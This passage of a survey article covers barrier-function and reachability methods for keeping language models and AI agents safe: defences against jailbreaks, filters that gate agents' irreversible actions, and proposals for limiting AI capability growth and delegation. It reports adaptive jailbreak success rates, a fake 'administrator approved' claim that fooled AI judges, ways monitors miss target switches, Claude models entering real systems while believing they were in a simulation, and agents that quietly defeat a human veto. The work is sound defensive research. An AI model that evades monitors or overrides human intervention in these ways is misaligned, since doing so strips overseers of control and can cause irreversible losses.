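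The extra clearance took about 56 times as much control effort. The comparison is also a little unfair to the older filter, which only had to keep h above zero. Moving its edge to h = 0.1 would give it a fixed clearance too, though it still wouldn't restore a larger one. Singh and colleagues make no claim about real language models. They also note that the "almost every" result holds only for each state separately. A finished model has one set of weights and passes through endless states, so someone would have to check the property for that model over the whole region where it operates.

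### Correcting hidden states

The third approach has gone furthest in practice. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes BarrierSteer, a method meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it has been trained to refuse. BarrierSteer edits a hidden state, the vector that the model has computed for the latest token at layer 20.

The filter uses four small neural networks trained on hidden states from safe and unsafe answers. All four outputs should be positive for a safe hidden state, and at least one should be negative for an unsafe one. The training data doesn't mark which words made an answer unsafe, so every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening such as "Sure". The filter combines the four outputs into one barrier function h, using the same smooth minimum that engineers use to handle several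 obstacles.

Let x(t) be the hidden state at the present token and v = x(t) − x(t−1) the step the model has just taken. If any of the networks gives a negative value, the filter replaces v with the nearest step u that satisfies

(slope of h at x(t))·u ≥ −k·h(x(t))

and sets the hidden state to x(t−1) + u. The closed-form projection from the robots' safety filters gives u directly, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token. The closest earlier method, SaP, which solves an optimisation problem at each such token, needs 191.

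Inside the safe set, a larger k is more permissive, but in BarrierSteer it makes the correction stronger. The filter does nothing while all the networks' outputs are positive, even if they are falling quickly, so h is normally negative by the time the filter acts and has to rise. If h is −2, it must rise by 0.02 per token with k = 0.01 and by 2 with k = 1. The leaking tank recovered faster with a larger k for the same reason.

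Even a small k can have a large effect, because the filter also cancels whatever part of the model's own step was lowering h. If the latest token took h from 1 to −2, the corrected step starts from the earlier state and raises h a little, when the original would have lowered it by 3. (This treats h as linear between the two states, which it isn't quite.)

BarrierSteer uses the formula of a control barrier function, but it applies the barrier condition to recover from a breach. It does not limit how quickly the model approaches one, so it would not slow down a loss.

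### How well the correction works

Tran and colleagues tested four open models on 80 harmful requests that had not appeared in training. The prompts came from nine known attack methods, which had also supplied the training data. The team then used an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work while the defence is on. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Known attacks, undefended (%) | Known attacks, BarrierSteer (%) | Adaptive attack, undefended (%) | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer (%) |
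|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

The defence is nearly perfect against known attacks. Against adaptive attacks, it ranges from very good on Llama-2 to poor on Gemma-2, where the standard deviation between runs was 23 points. The paper's text gives k = 0.01 for these results, but the figures for every model except Qwen2 match the paper's own results for k = 0.1. At k = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73 per cent of the time against Gemma-2, slightly more often than with no defence.

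Raising k further didn't help Gemma-2 either. The adaptive attack succeeded between 53 and 69 per cent of the time at every setting from 0.1 to 1. This is probably because the attack finds prompts whose hidden states the networks score as safe, so the filter never acts and k makes no difference.

On Qwen2-1.5B, a larger k stops more attacks but has drawbacks. The table includes the share of harmless prompts that sound dangerous that the model refused, and its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

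| Setting | Adaptive attack succeeds (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62 | 28 | 56 | 25 |
| k = 0.01 | 25 | 29 | 56 | 13 |
| k = 0.1 | 13 | 60 | 50 | 12 |
| k = 0.3 | 1 | 70 | 44 | 11 |
| k = 1 | 3 | 77 | 38 | 7 |

At k = 1 the model is hardly usable as an assistant. It refuses three out of four harmless questions, and its MMLU score loses more than half of its margin over random guessing, which would score about 25.

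The mathematics score fell by half even at k = 0.01, where the knowledge score didn't change. The mathematics score was just as low at k = 0.001. Three other methods that edit hidden states, including SaP, caused almost the same drop, so the cause may be something these methods share rather than the barrier condition. The other three models each lost less than two points in the main results.

A comparison on Gemma-2 suggests that the control rule does help. Tran and colleagues used the same networks only to detect when to intervene, then pushed the hidden state in a fixed direction. Known attacks succeeded 18 or 12.5 per cent of the time, depending on the type of push, compared with zero for the full method. The direction and size of the correction therefore mattered, as well as its timing.

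Their experiment with many barriers is harder to interpret. They trained one network for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud or violence, and merged them. Harmful answers from Qwen2 fell from 22.8 to 0.9 per cent, compared with an average of 4.7 per cent for a single barrier. But they set the smoothing constant κ to 0.01, which can put the merged value as much as ln(14)/0.01, or about 264, below the smallest of the 14 values. With k = 1, the filter then requires a rise of that order whenever it acts. With κ = 10, where the merged function follows the true minimum closely, 8.5 per cent of answers were harmful, worse than with one barrier. The low rate at κ = 0.01 may therefore come more from stronger steering than from combining the barriers. They report no test of how useful the answers still were.

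### Forecasting the rest of the answer

A reachability method tries to act before the text turns bad. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, call theirs BRT-Align, after the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which a system will end up in failure. They start from a classifier for offensive language and define ℓ as 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive. A neural network then learns to predict, from the hidden state, the lowest value that ℓ will reach before the answer ends:

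V(x) = the smallest ℓ along the rest of the answer

If ℓ takes the values 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 over the next four tokens, V is already −0.2 at the first, so a monitor can raise the alarm three tokens early. One version of the network learns by working backwards from later tokens to earlier ones, as the grid method for the viability kernel does. Another learns to predict ℓ for the finished answer.

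BRT-Align does not intervene while V stays above a threshold. When V falls below it, the program tries small random changes to the hidden state and keeps the one that gives the highest V. This is least-restrictive control, and it does not limit how fast V may fall toward the threshold.

Unlike the car's value function, which assumed the best possible braking, V assumes that nobody intervenes and that the model always picks its most probable token. A negative V therefore means that the text will go wrong if left alone, but it is not a point of no return, because steering may still correct the text.

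Karnik and Bansal tested five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters and report more accurate and earlier detection than SaP and one other method. Their method differs less from BarrierSteer than it seems to, because BarrierSteer's training labels every token of a bad answer as unsafe, so its networks also learn to recognise openings that tend to lead to bad answers. CBF-LLM's classifier scores only the words already written and doesn't predict how the answer will end.

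### What the guarantee covers

CBF-LLM's guarantee on the score is about as strong as any in the field, because the equation of motion is exact and the filter checks h for the actual text that the next token will produce. If the text starts with a positive score and the filter always finds an acceptable token, the score stays positive.

Text that the classifier scores as positive can still have a negative meaning. In the 2024 experiment, the classifier accepted as positive a blocklist output addressed to the would-be researcher, "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." In the 2025 experiment, the filter kept the classifier's score above zero throughout, but GPT-5-mini's positiveness ratings of the filtered texts averaged only about 0.37 out of 1 for most settings.

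BarrierSteer doesn't guarantee even a safe score. Its proof relies on a linear approximation around the current hidden state, and Tran and colleagues say that one correction may leave the state outside the safe set. Later layers can also turn a hidden state that looks safe into unsafe words. No one has verified the barrier networks either. Methods for proving a learned barrier correct already struggle with six state variables, and a hidden state in Qwen2-1.5B has 1,536.

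The measured results have a related weakness. Tran and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training data and to count successful attacks, so a harmful answer that it labelled harmless would count as a success for the defence. Karnik and Bansal likewise measure the safety of steered answers with the classifier that defined ℓ. A separate judge, preferably a human for a sample of the answers, would show how much of the improvement is real.

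### Whether a bad draft is a loss

A program can delete the last fifty tokens of a draft and restore the earlier state exactly, whereas a car crash can't be undone. Nothing is lost until somebody reads the text or a program acts on it. Before then, the failure set isn't absorbing, because a draft that enters it can always be brought back out.

This allows a much simpler safeguard, in which the model writes the whole answer, a classifier checks it, and the program either releases it or discards it and tries again. The classifier sees complete sentences, so it passes the text about the clumsy friend with high aspirations. Miyaoka and Inoue object that stopping the model whenever its text becomes undesirable is too strong an intervention, but trying again is milder than stopping. If a quarter of drafts fail, independently of one another, the model needs 1.33 drafts on average, and three failures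 in a row happen less than 2 per cent of the time. But a good jailbreak may make nearly every draft fail, and then the program has to refuse.

The main drawback of holding back the whole answer is the wait. A 300-token answer takes 34 seconds at the speed of the unfiltered model in the 2025 experiment. Most chatbots show words as they are generated, which makes each token final once it is on the screen. Holding back only the latest twenty or so tokens would be a compromise, since the program could still withdraw those.

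The model can always stop, even when it can't withdraw anything it has written. Ending the answer adds no words, so h does not change and the barrier condition holds for every r, just as full braking satisfied it for the car. Stopping is a good fallback unless the text is more dangerous half finished, as "take all the tablets" would be without "over ten days".

Harm can become permanent once text is released. A reader can't forget at will a working recipe for a poison or someone else's medical records, and an answer that a program runs as a command may take effect at once. A barrier on the wording can reduce how often such text gets out, but it doesn't measure what the reader can now do. In CBF-LLM, a poison recipe written in a cheerful tone would have a high h. A user could also collect one harmless piece of the recipe in each of ten conversations. No single text would come near the edge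 of the safe set, so a filter that starts afresh with every conversation wouldn't intervene.

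## Guarding AI agents whose actions cannot be undone

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can pay an invoice, delete a folder or steer a car. Unlike a bad draft, which a program can discard, a completed payment can't be recalled, so a filter has to check each action before it takes effect.

The agent and its filter rarely observe the whole state. A shopping agent reads the text of a web page, which may not mention a subscription that renews tomorrow. Many of an agent's actions are also large and, unlike a car's braking, can't be adjusted by small amounts. An email can't be partly sent, and a single purchase may use up the whole margin. Because such actions change the state in jumps, the filter has to apply the barrier condition step by step.

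Refusing to act can also cause irreversible loss. A chatbot that declines to answer usually does no harm, but a driving model that declines to steer leaves the car heading for an obstacle, and an agent that declines to pay an insurance premium lets the policy lapse.

### Defining failure by its outcome

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, present ReGuard, a guardrail that tries to recover from danger instead of refusing to act. They define failure by what happens in the world. For a shopping agent, the margin is

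ℓ = budget − cart total

and for a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. A classifier that judges wording can't measure either, because "add to cart" reads the same for the first item and for the one that breaks the budget.

They use this margin to define a safety value function, V(z), which measures how close the agent will come to failure if it acts as safely as it can from now on. This is the value function from reachability analysis, except that z is the agent's summary of what it has recently seen and done, not the true state. One summary may fit several real situations, and a cautious guardrail would then need an action that is safe in all of them. Pandya and colleagues mention this case but treat the summary as if it identified a single state.

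Suppose a shopping cart holds five $12 items and five $8 items, for a total of $100. The budget is $50, and the agent may remove five items before checkout. If only the final total counts, the value of a cart is $50 minus the lowest total the agent can still reach. That total is $40 at the start, so the value is $10. Each time the agent removes an $8 item, it gives up the chance to remove a $12 one, and the value falls by $4. After three such removals the value is −$2, so the agent can no longer meet the budget, even though it has two removals left and nobody has paid yet.

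### Switching at the point of no return

ReGuard learns a monitor and a recovery policy together. The monitor estimates Q, the value that would remain after a proposed action. If Q is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the recovery policy's action.

This is least-restrictive control, so ReGuard is related to the control barrier function, but it doesn't limit how fast the margin shrinks. With perfect estimates, it would let the shopping agent make two mistakes, which lower the value from 10 to 6 and then to 2, and would block the third. A barrier condition with a retained fraction of 0.5 would allow the first mistake but block the second, because 2 is less than half of 6. ReGuard also replaces the whole action, while the barrier filters that Du and Chan describe change a language model's command as little as possible.

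Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard by reinforcement learning in a simulator, starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The network learns to satisfy

Q = (1 − γ)·ℓ(next) + γ·min(ℓ(next), best Q afterwards)

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The discount makes the equation easier to solve, but it also makes the estimate optimistic. Suppose a car will be 5 metres from an obstacle after the next step, and the best value afterwards is −0.3, so it is certain to crash. With γ = 0.9, Q is 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23, which counts as safe. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

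### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, the model read a text description of the car's position, heading and nearby obstacles, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Here each controller drove the whole way.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the true state | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Trained on single actions, labelled using the true state | 81.9 | 16.2 |
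| Trained on single actions, labelled by a language model | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the controller that knew the true state. The gap between the two controllers trained on single actions was far larger, and they differed only in who supplied the labels, so the quality of the training signal mattered a great deal. GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) had no training for this task and are well behind the models of late 2026, so the table does not show how well a current model would drive without a guardrail.

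The weak part of ReGuard was its monitor, which passed 99 per cent of the actions from which the recovery policy could still keep the car safe but recognised only 56 per cent of those from which it could not. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates how well the policy can recover. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction, flagging 92 per cent of unsafe actions but passing only 2 per cent of safe ones. When a loss is permanent, the 44 per cent of unsafe actions that ReGuard's monitor missed are a serious fault. A designer could reduce such misses by requiring Q to stay above some positive number, but this would lead to more interventions.

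ReGuard also raised the success rate of three other language models when it guarded them as they drove. It was compared with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which a moving car can't do. Pairing it with a good recovery policy hardly helped, because it raised the alarm too late for recovery. A monitor therefore has to learn which situations its own fallback can handle.

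In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart within a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o. Untrained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters succeeded with four or five. With only eight carts, ReGuard's true success rate could be anywhere from about 47 to nearly 100 per cent, and its lead of two carts over the best Llama model could easily be due to chance. The task can also be solved trivially by removing the five most expensive items. The test can't show how the method would handle hidden fees, changing prices or urgent purchases.

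In a third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. It stepped in when the driver's intended action looked unsafe, and cut the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. With a driver who followed only advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. ReGuard received the correct steering action in its prompt, so the test measured its timing and persuasiveness. Its influence depended on whether the driver listened, a part of the state it could not observe.

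ReGuard needs a simulator that produces reliable outcomes, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many areas where agents work don't have one. Developers can simulate thousands of car crashes, but nobody has an accurate simulator of how a company's customers would react to an email sent by mistake.

### What a gate can enforce

A simpler guard allows or blocks each tool call before it runs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which rules such a guard can enforce without ever blocking an agent that is following them.

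A gate can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a specific step that the gate can detect from the actions so far. It can enforce a cap on daily transfers by adding up past transfers and rejecting the next one if it would exceed the cap. It can also enforce a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. The barrier condition h(next) ≥ r·h(now) is also enforceable if the gate can calculate both values, because any violation occurs in a single step.

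The gate cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because when the agent proposes a payment, there is no way to tell whether a confirmation will follow. The gate can't take back a payment it has allowed, but if it blocks the payment, it may be blocking an agent that would have confirmed. An operator can avoid this by requiring the confirmation first, or by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives.

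The theorem assumes that the gate can check the facts the rule depends on. For a rule against emailing personal data to strangers, the gate needs a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether a text contains personal data. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks and planted attacks for agents. When Ray set a target of missing at most 5 per cent of violations, the calibration procedure made every judge block everything. In another test, appending a short claim that an administrator had already approved the request raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

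Ray then ran an agent on 949 tasks with and without a gate. With the stricter gate, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the gate blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the agent completed 18.0 per cent of its tasks, down from 25.4 per cent. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. After a block, the agent tries something else, which may be worse. An operator therefore can't judge how well a gate will work from the logs of an unguarded agent, and has to test the gate and the agent together.

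In the theorem, a blocked action has no effect on the outside world, so it can't break a rule. This works for a spending cap, but a rule for steering commands has to include the consequences of doing nothing.

### Losses that happen in an instant

Two economists at the US Federal Reserve argue that guarding an agent while it runs cannot prevent irreversible losses at all. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, a preliminary paper that gives their own views, model such a loss as a random event that takes no time. A wire transfer goes out or a trade executes, and by the time a monitor detects it, the loss is complete. If these events occur at an average rate Λ, the probability of at least one during a period T is

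1 − exp(−Λ·T)

At a rate of 1 per cent a month, the probability reaches 11.3 per cent over a year. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this probability stays the same no matter how many monitors the operator installs, how often they check or how forcefully they intervene. The operator can lower it only by making the dangerous action unavailable to the agent.

The proof follows almost immediately from its main assumption, that Λ depends only on the actions available to the agent and that nothing the operator does at runtime changes it. The simulations confirm the formula, but they can't test the assumption because they draw the time of the loss independently of the controls.

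A filter that checks each payment before sending it violates the assumption, because the filter influences whether the payment goes out. Nagaraj and Lee remark that runtime control can help if there is any delay between starting an action and its becoming irrevocable. They count adding such a delay, for instance with a confirmation step, as prevention. They also count a trading gateway's limit on order size as prevention, although the gateway operates while the agent is running. Their result therefore applies to monitors that react after an irrevocable action, and it supports using filters that act beforehand.

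Such a filter has to hold the action until the check finishes. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports that in five software frameworks for building agents, an action could take effect before the human approval meant to control it. An approval step like that only monitors the action, and rejecting an email or a payment after it has gone out does not undo it.

### A filter that acts first

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter that restricts which tool calls an agent can make. An engineer describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is inside a protected directory. For each combination of facts, the filter lists the permitted types of tool call. One type, HALT, is always permitted. It ends the task and hands control to a person.

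The method uses logs of past runs to estimate how often each call leads to each new situation. It then works backwards from the end of the task to calculate the highest probability of irreversible harm that any sequence of permitted calls could produce. If that probability exceeds the operator's risk budget, the program removes calls from the permitted set until the probability is within the budget. The method calculates this bound for an agent that always makes the worst permitted choice, so the bound remains valid when the operator replaces the language model.

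Suppose one call has a 1 per cent chance of causing permanent harm. An agent that makes the call 20 times has an 18 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. A risk budget of 5 per cent allows at most five calls, and to enforce it the filter needs a record of how many the agent has made. The budget limits the total risk of a task but not how quickly the agent may take that risk.

In a file-system test, seven controllers using the filter produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. Six of the controllers were built on language models with downloadable weights. If the episodes are independent, the true rate of unsafe outcomes could still be about 0.3 per cent. In another test, the logs contained no examples of a real danger. A simpler method based on observed frequencies classified the system as safe and then failed, while the filter stayed within its bound. The filter accounts for outcomes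 missing from the logs, but only if the engineer has listed them as possible.

The filter needs a lot of data, which is a serious limitation. Suppose a filter tracks 100 combinations of situation and call, with a confidence level of 95 per cent. For a call with two possible outcomes, the upper bound on the share of harmful uses is still 6.4 per cent after 1,000 recorded uses without any harm. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 4.1 million such uses. The filter will therefore have to forbid many calls that are rarely harmful, unless the engineer can show from how a tool works that the harm is impossible.

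The guarantee also requires that the chosen facts include everything relevant to what happens next. Stopping must always be possible and safe too, so the guarantee does not apply to the moving car.

The experiment shows that a runtime filter can prevent irreversible harm, but the remaining harm behaves much as Nagaraj and Lee describe. If a permitted call sometimes destroys something for reasons the filter can't observe, closer monitoring won't help, so the operator can only forbid the call, limit how often the agent makes it, or change the tool.

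### Losses that build up gradually

Monitoring is more useful when a loss builds up over time. Nagaraj and Lee show that it can work only if

detection time + reaction time < margin ÷ speed of the loss

In one example, a trading agent has a margin of 2 units below its borrowing limit and uses up 0.1 units a second, so it reaches the limit in 20 seconds. The monitors need about 35 readings to detect a problem with confidence. That takes 3.5 seconds at ten readings a second, which is soon enough, but more than 17 minutes at one reading every 30 seconds.

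A rate limit improves the odds because it slows the loss as the margin shrinks. With a decay rate of k = 0.05 per second, the agent could still use up 0.1 units a second at first, but 0.74 units would remain after 20 seconds. As with the car, the margin left at any moment would last at least 1/k, or 20 seconds, if the loss continued at its current rate.

A governance scheme from April 2026 estimates this remaining time directly. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply viability theory to an agent's behaviour over many operations. Their system, RiskGate, measures three distances to a limit. The limits concern how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern, how unequally the system treats different groups of customers, and how stable the system's own settings are. It combines the distances into a weighted average called the viability index,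 fits a straight line to the last 50 values, and calculates

t* = index ÷ (rate at which the index is falling)

Marín and Chaudhary's worked example shows a weakness in the average. An agent screens loan applications, and the gap between the rejection rates of a minority and of everyone else slowly grows. After 300 applications, the three distances are 0.960, 0.376 and 0.833, and the index is 0.760. The index is falling by 0.000624 per application, so t* is about 1,219 more applications. But only the fairness distance is falling, and it will reach zero after about 181 more. t* therefore overstates the remaining time almost sevenfold, an error in the dangerous direction, although Marín and Chaudhary call it conservative. They acknowledge that a separate estimate for each limit would fix this. In the example, another rule that tracks the gap itself prompts the system to act at application 300.

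RiskGate can tighten its limits or stop the agent on its own, but it cannot loosen the limits. This prevents an attacker from tricking it into loosening them, but it also means that after a false alarm a person has to loosen the limits or restart the agent. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the system always has an allowed response, but only because stopping counts as one. They have not yet measured how often RiskGate detects real problems or raises false alarms.

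Another of their examples involves five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just under a $5,000 approval threshold. The index stays near 0.91 throughout. A separate rule detects the pattern and blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has already been sent. A $5,000 cap on the total would have blocked the second transfer.

### A design sequence for an operator

An operator can first classify the agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them. This classification has to be based on each action's effect. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that a text classifier will label a command to delete an entire disk based on the surrounding words, not on the fact that the deletion is irreversible. The name of the tool isn't enough either, because the same tool can delete a harmless temporary file or the only copy of a contract.

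Often the operator can move an action into a safer class. Nagaraj and Lee give examples for three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Make the action reversible | Require approval | Remove the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and deploys code | Work on a temporary copy | Approval before release | Withdraw access to live systems |
| Trades | Hold only assets that are easy to sell, and hedge | Approval by the trading desk | Enforce an order limit at the gateway |
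| Serves customers | Write drafts only | Approval by an employee | Withdraw access to payments |

For the irreversible actions that remain, the operator chooses h. Suppose an agent pays a household's bills and does its shopping. The account holds $10,000, the household never wants less than $2,000 in it, and rent of $1,500 is due. A suitable margin is

h = balance − floor − bills already due

or $6,500. Paying the rent lowers the balance and the bills due by the same amount, so h doesn't change and the filter lets the payment through. If h left out the bills, the filter might block the rent as too large a loss and cause the very harm it should prevent. The balance should also exclude card payments that the bank hasn't processed yet.

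The figures for h should come from the bank rather than from the agent's description of its situation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests while reasoning, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, that they were in a simulation. A barrier computed from the models' view of their situation would have shown no loss, and one model's reasoning would also have misled a monitor that read it.

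Extra monitors help only if they have independent sources of information. Nagaraj and Lee describe a set of monitors that count a coding agent's destructive operations but don't record their targets. If the agent keeps the number of operations constant but switches their target from a scratch copy to the main version, none of the monitors will detect the change. If five monitors read the same log and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their outputs reduces the error variance by only 16 per cent.

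Next, the operator sets the largest loss allowed per step and defines a step as a period of time. A retained fraction of r = 0.9 per day lets the agent spend up to $650 of the $6,500 today. If the same fraction applied to each purchase instead, 20 purchases in a few minutes could leave only about $790 of the margin. If several agents share the account, one program has to approve their purchases one at a time. Otherwise, ten agents could each read a margin of $6,500, spend $650 at the same time and together use up the whole margin.

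Some necessary purchases will exceed the daily limit. The filter would block a $900 repair that the household can afford, because a repair of that size would require a margin of at least $9,000. The operator can let a person approve such exceptions. The operator should also set a maximum for any single action, because a margin of $100,000 would otherwise permit a $10,000 mistake.

Finally, the operator names the fallback for each kind of action. For an optional purchase, the agent can leave the item in the cart. For a deletion, it can move the file to a holding area for 30 days. A half-finished change to a database may need a rollback, because stopping midway could leave the records inconsistent. A vehicle needs a tested manoeuvre that brings it to a safe stop.

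The fallback should also cover an agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions. In their tests with language models, Baheri and Wei let the agent try again after a refusal but stopped the task at the fourth refusal in a row. If the fallback is to ask a person, the operator has to decide what the agent does when nobody answers in time. For example, the agent can let a discount expire but should probably pay an insurance premium that is due.

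## Proposals to limit the pace of AI development and delegation

A household can limit what its agent spends because the bank reports the balance and a filter can refuse a payment. Some researchers, companies and lawmakers want much broader limits, such as on how capable AI becomes, how fast it gets there, and how much authority people hand over to it. None of their proposals is a control barrier function, which would require a measurable state, a model of how that state changes, an input that can always slow the change, and, in practice, someone with the authority to apply that input. The academic work is theoretical, and the public proposals are not yet in force.

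### A ceiling on capability

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask whether AI that helps build better AI could make capability infinite in a finite time. They write the growth of capability, I, as

dI/dt = F(I, x, u)

where x lists compute, data, energy and capital. The input u includes a cap on electrical power, a throttle on computing jobs and an evaluation gate that holds a system back until it passes tests.

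The outcome depends on how strongly capability feeds its own growth. If dI/dt = I and capability starts at 1, it reaches about 22,000 after ten years but is finite at every date. If dI/dt = I², it becomes infinite after one year. The paper's stabilization theorem supposes that the controls keep dI/dt ≤ a(I), for some positive function a with

∫ ds/a(s) = ∞

taken from the present capability upwards. This integral is the time it would take to reach infinity at the fastest permitted rate. If that time is infinite, capability can't become infinite by any finite date.

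The theorem's condition does not keep capability below a ceiling. The function a(I) = I meets the condition, yet capability that starts at 1 and grows at that rate passes 100 after 4.6 years. Contrary to a further clause, capability can also grow without bound when a has an upper limit. With a = 1, for example, it can grow by one unit a year forever.

Jafari and colleagues list barrier certificates that hold capability below a ceiling among their contributions, but they omit the design "for brevity". By analogy with the village tank, the obvious candidate is h = ceiling − I, which gives the condition

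dI/dt ≤ k·(ceiling − I)

With a ceiling of 10 and k = 0.5 per year, capability could grow by at most 1 unit a year at a level of 8 and 0.5 units a year at a level of 9. To establish that this is a valid barrier function, someone would have to show that the power cap, throttle and gate can always slow growth to the allowed rate.

The framework assumes that capability changes smoothly, so it does not cover a discovery that raises capability overnight. It also assumes that the growth rate is a factor that depends on current capability, multiplied by usable effort, which power and bandwidth limit. Operators can measure power, temperature, bandwidth and benchmark scores, but they have no instrument for measuring the capability gained per bit of information processed, which rises whenever someone finds a better algorithm. A laboratory with a fixed power supply could double its progress by halving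 the computation each experiment needs.

Another problem is that the capability scale has an upper limit, so capability could never become infinite on it, with or without controls. The scale rises by one unit when the average ratio of a model's benchmark errors to their lowest possible level falls to 37 per cent of its former value, but that ratio can't go below 1. If it is 2 today, capability can rise by at most 0.69 units.

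Jafari and colleagues test for runaway growth by estimating how many per cent faster capability grows when its level rises by 1 per cent, and they treat a result above 1 as a warning. The result depends on where the capability scale starts, although they state that the test doesn't depend on such choices. For example, if the result is 1 at a capability score of 1, adding 9 to every score changes the result to 10, even though the growth is the same.

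### Speed and self-amplification

A power cap and an evaluation gate also do different jobs, as Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes clear. In Burtsev's model, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next if

R = χ·a/σ

is above 1. Here a is how much a gain in capability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing and integration, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder.

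The formula for R doesn't include the amount of compute. If a is 0.8, χ is 0.75 and σ is 0.5, then R is 1.2. Halving the compute slows progress but leaves R at 1.2, so improvements still amplify one another. A gate that halved χ would lower R to 0.6. A gate that only delayed each new model would leave R unchanged, but it would slow the amplification, whose rate can't exceed ln(R) divided by the length of the development cycle.

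Limits on individual laboratories may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements at either one add 0.4 at the other through shared papers, tools and staff. Together they have an R of 1.1, although each is below 1 alone. Burtsev uses only assumed values and explains that R can't be inferred from a benchmark trend, since fast progress may come from spending alone. A regulator would need to estimate the feedback and the growing difficulty of research over several generations of models.

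### Keeping irreversible decisions with people

Another approach limits what AI may do without human approval, however capable it is. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, measure the power of a person, institution or AI system by its control mass:

control mass = decisions per day × impact × reach × share that takes effect without outside reversal

Reach is the number of places or processes that a decision affects.

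Their boundary stabilization theorem has three conditions: AI has no authority over irreversible decisions; it has no direct control of critical resources, such as weapons, computing clusters or capital accounts; and its authority to expand its own permissions and capacity grows no faster than a rate ε, which outsiders set and review. Under these conditions, according to the theorem, the largest control mass stays with a human institution.

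For irreversible decisions, the conclusion is already built into the first condition, which sets the last factor in the formula to zero. AI therefore has no control mass over these decisions, and any institution that has some has more than AI does.

The conclusion doesn't follow when all decisions are counted together. Suppose an AI system approves 100,000 small refunds a day, each with an impact of 1, and nobody reviews them. The company's board makes one decision a day with an impact of 10,000. Refunds are easy to reverse, so the AI system can meet all three conditions while having ten times the board's control mass. The last step of the proof excludes such cases because it covers only "the sovereignty-relevant domain".

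The third condition sets a constant limit on how fast an AI system's authority to expand itself can grow. If ε is one unit a year, that authority can grow by 50 units in 50 years, so the condition doesn't imply the theorem's fixed upper bound either. A barrier condition would set a maximum and reduce the permitted growth rate as the system approached it.

The conditions are still a sensible list of powers to withhold from AI, and Shu and Wei describe well why organisations hand those powers over. A firm lets AI make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, then handle exceptions, and eventually manage credentials. Each step saves time and looks reasonable. The theorem doesn't cover this process because it assumes that the conditions always hold.

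Shu and Wei answer three objections. The first is that their central quantity is a metaphor. They reply that market power isn't a physical substance either, yet economists find it useful. The second is that AI can't take control while it depends on people. They reply that bureaucracies and financial networks also depend on people, yet produce results that no individual governs. The third is that they overstate how unusual AI is. They reply that other technologies are dangerous too, but AI is getting better at making decisions just as it becomes much easier to deploy. The point about bureaucracies seems right. The comparison with market power defends the concept, but setting a limit also requires numbers, and Shu and Wei call the lack of empirical work their most important limitation.

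### Keeping a working way to intervene

A human veto can stop working as AI agents learn new skills. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a group of agents that runs deliveries. At first every dispatch needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Then some agents learn to store old routes, and others learn to repair broken communication links. When the supervisor next tries to close the region, vehicles keep going there, although no agent has exceeded its role. Until then, the usual measures of performance and compliance show nothing wrong.

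Han and Boyle call an intervention feasible if it meets two requirements:

risk ≤ ε and service ≥ u

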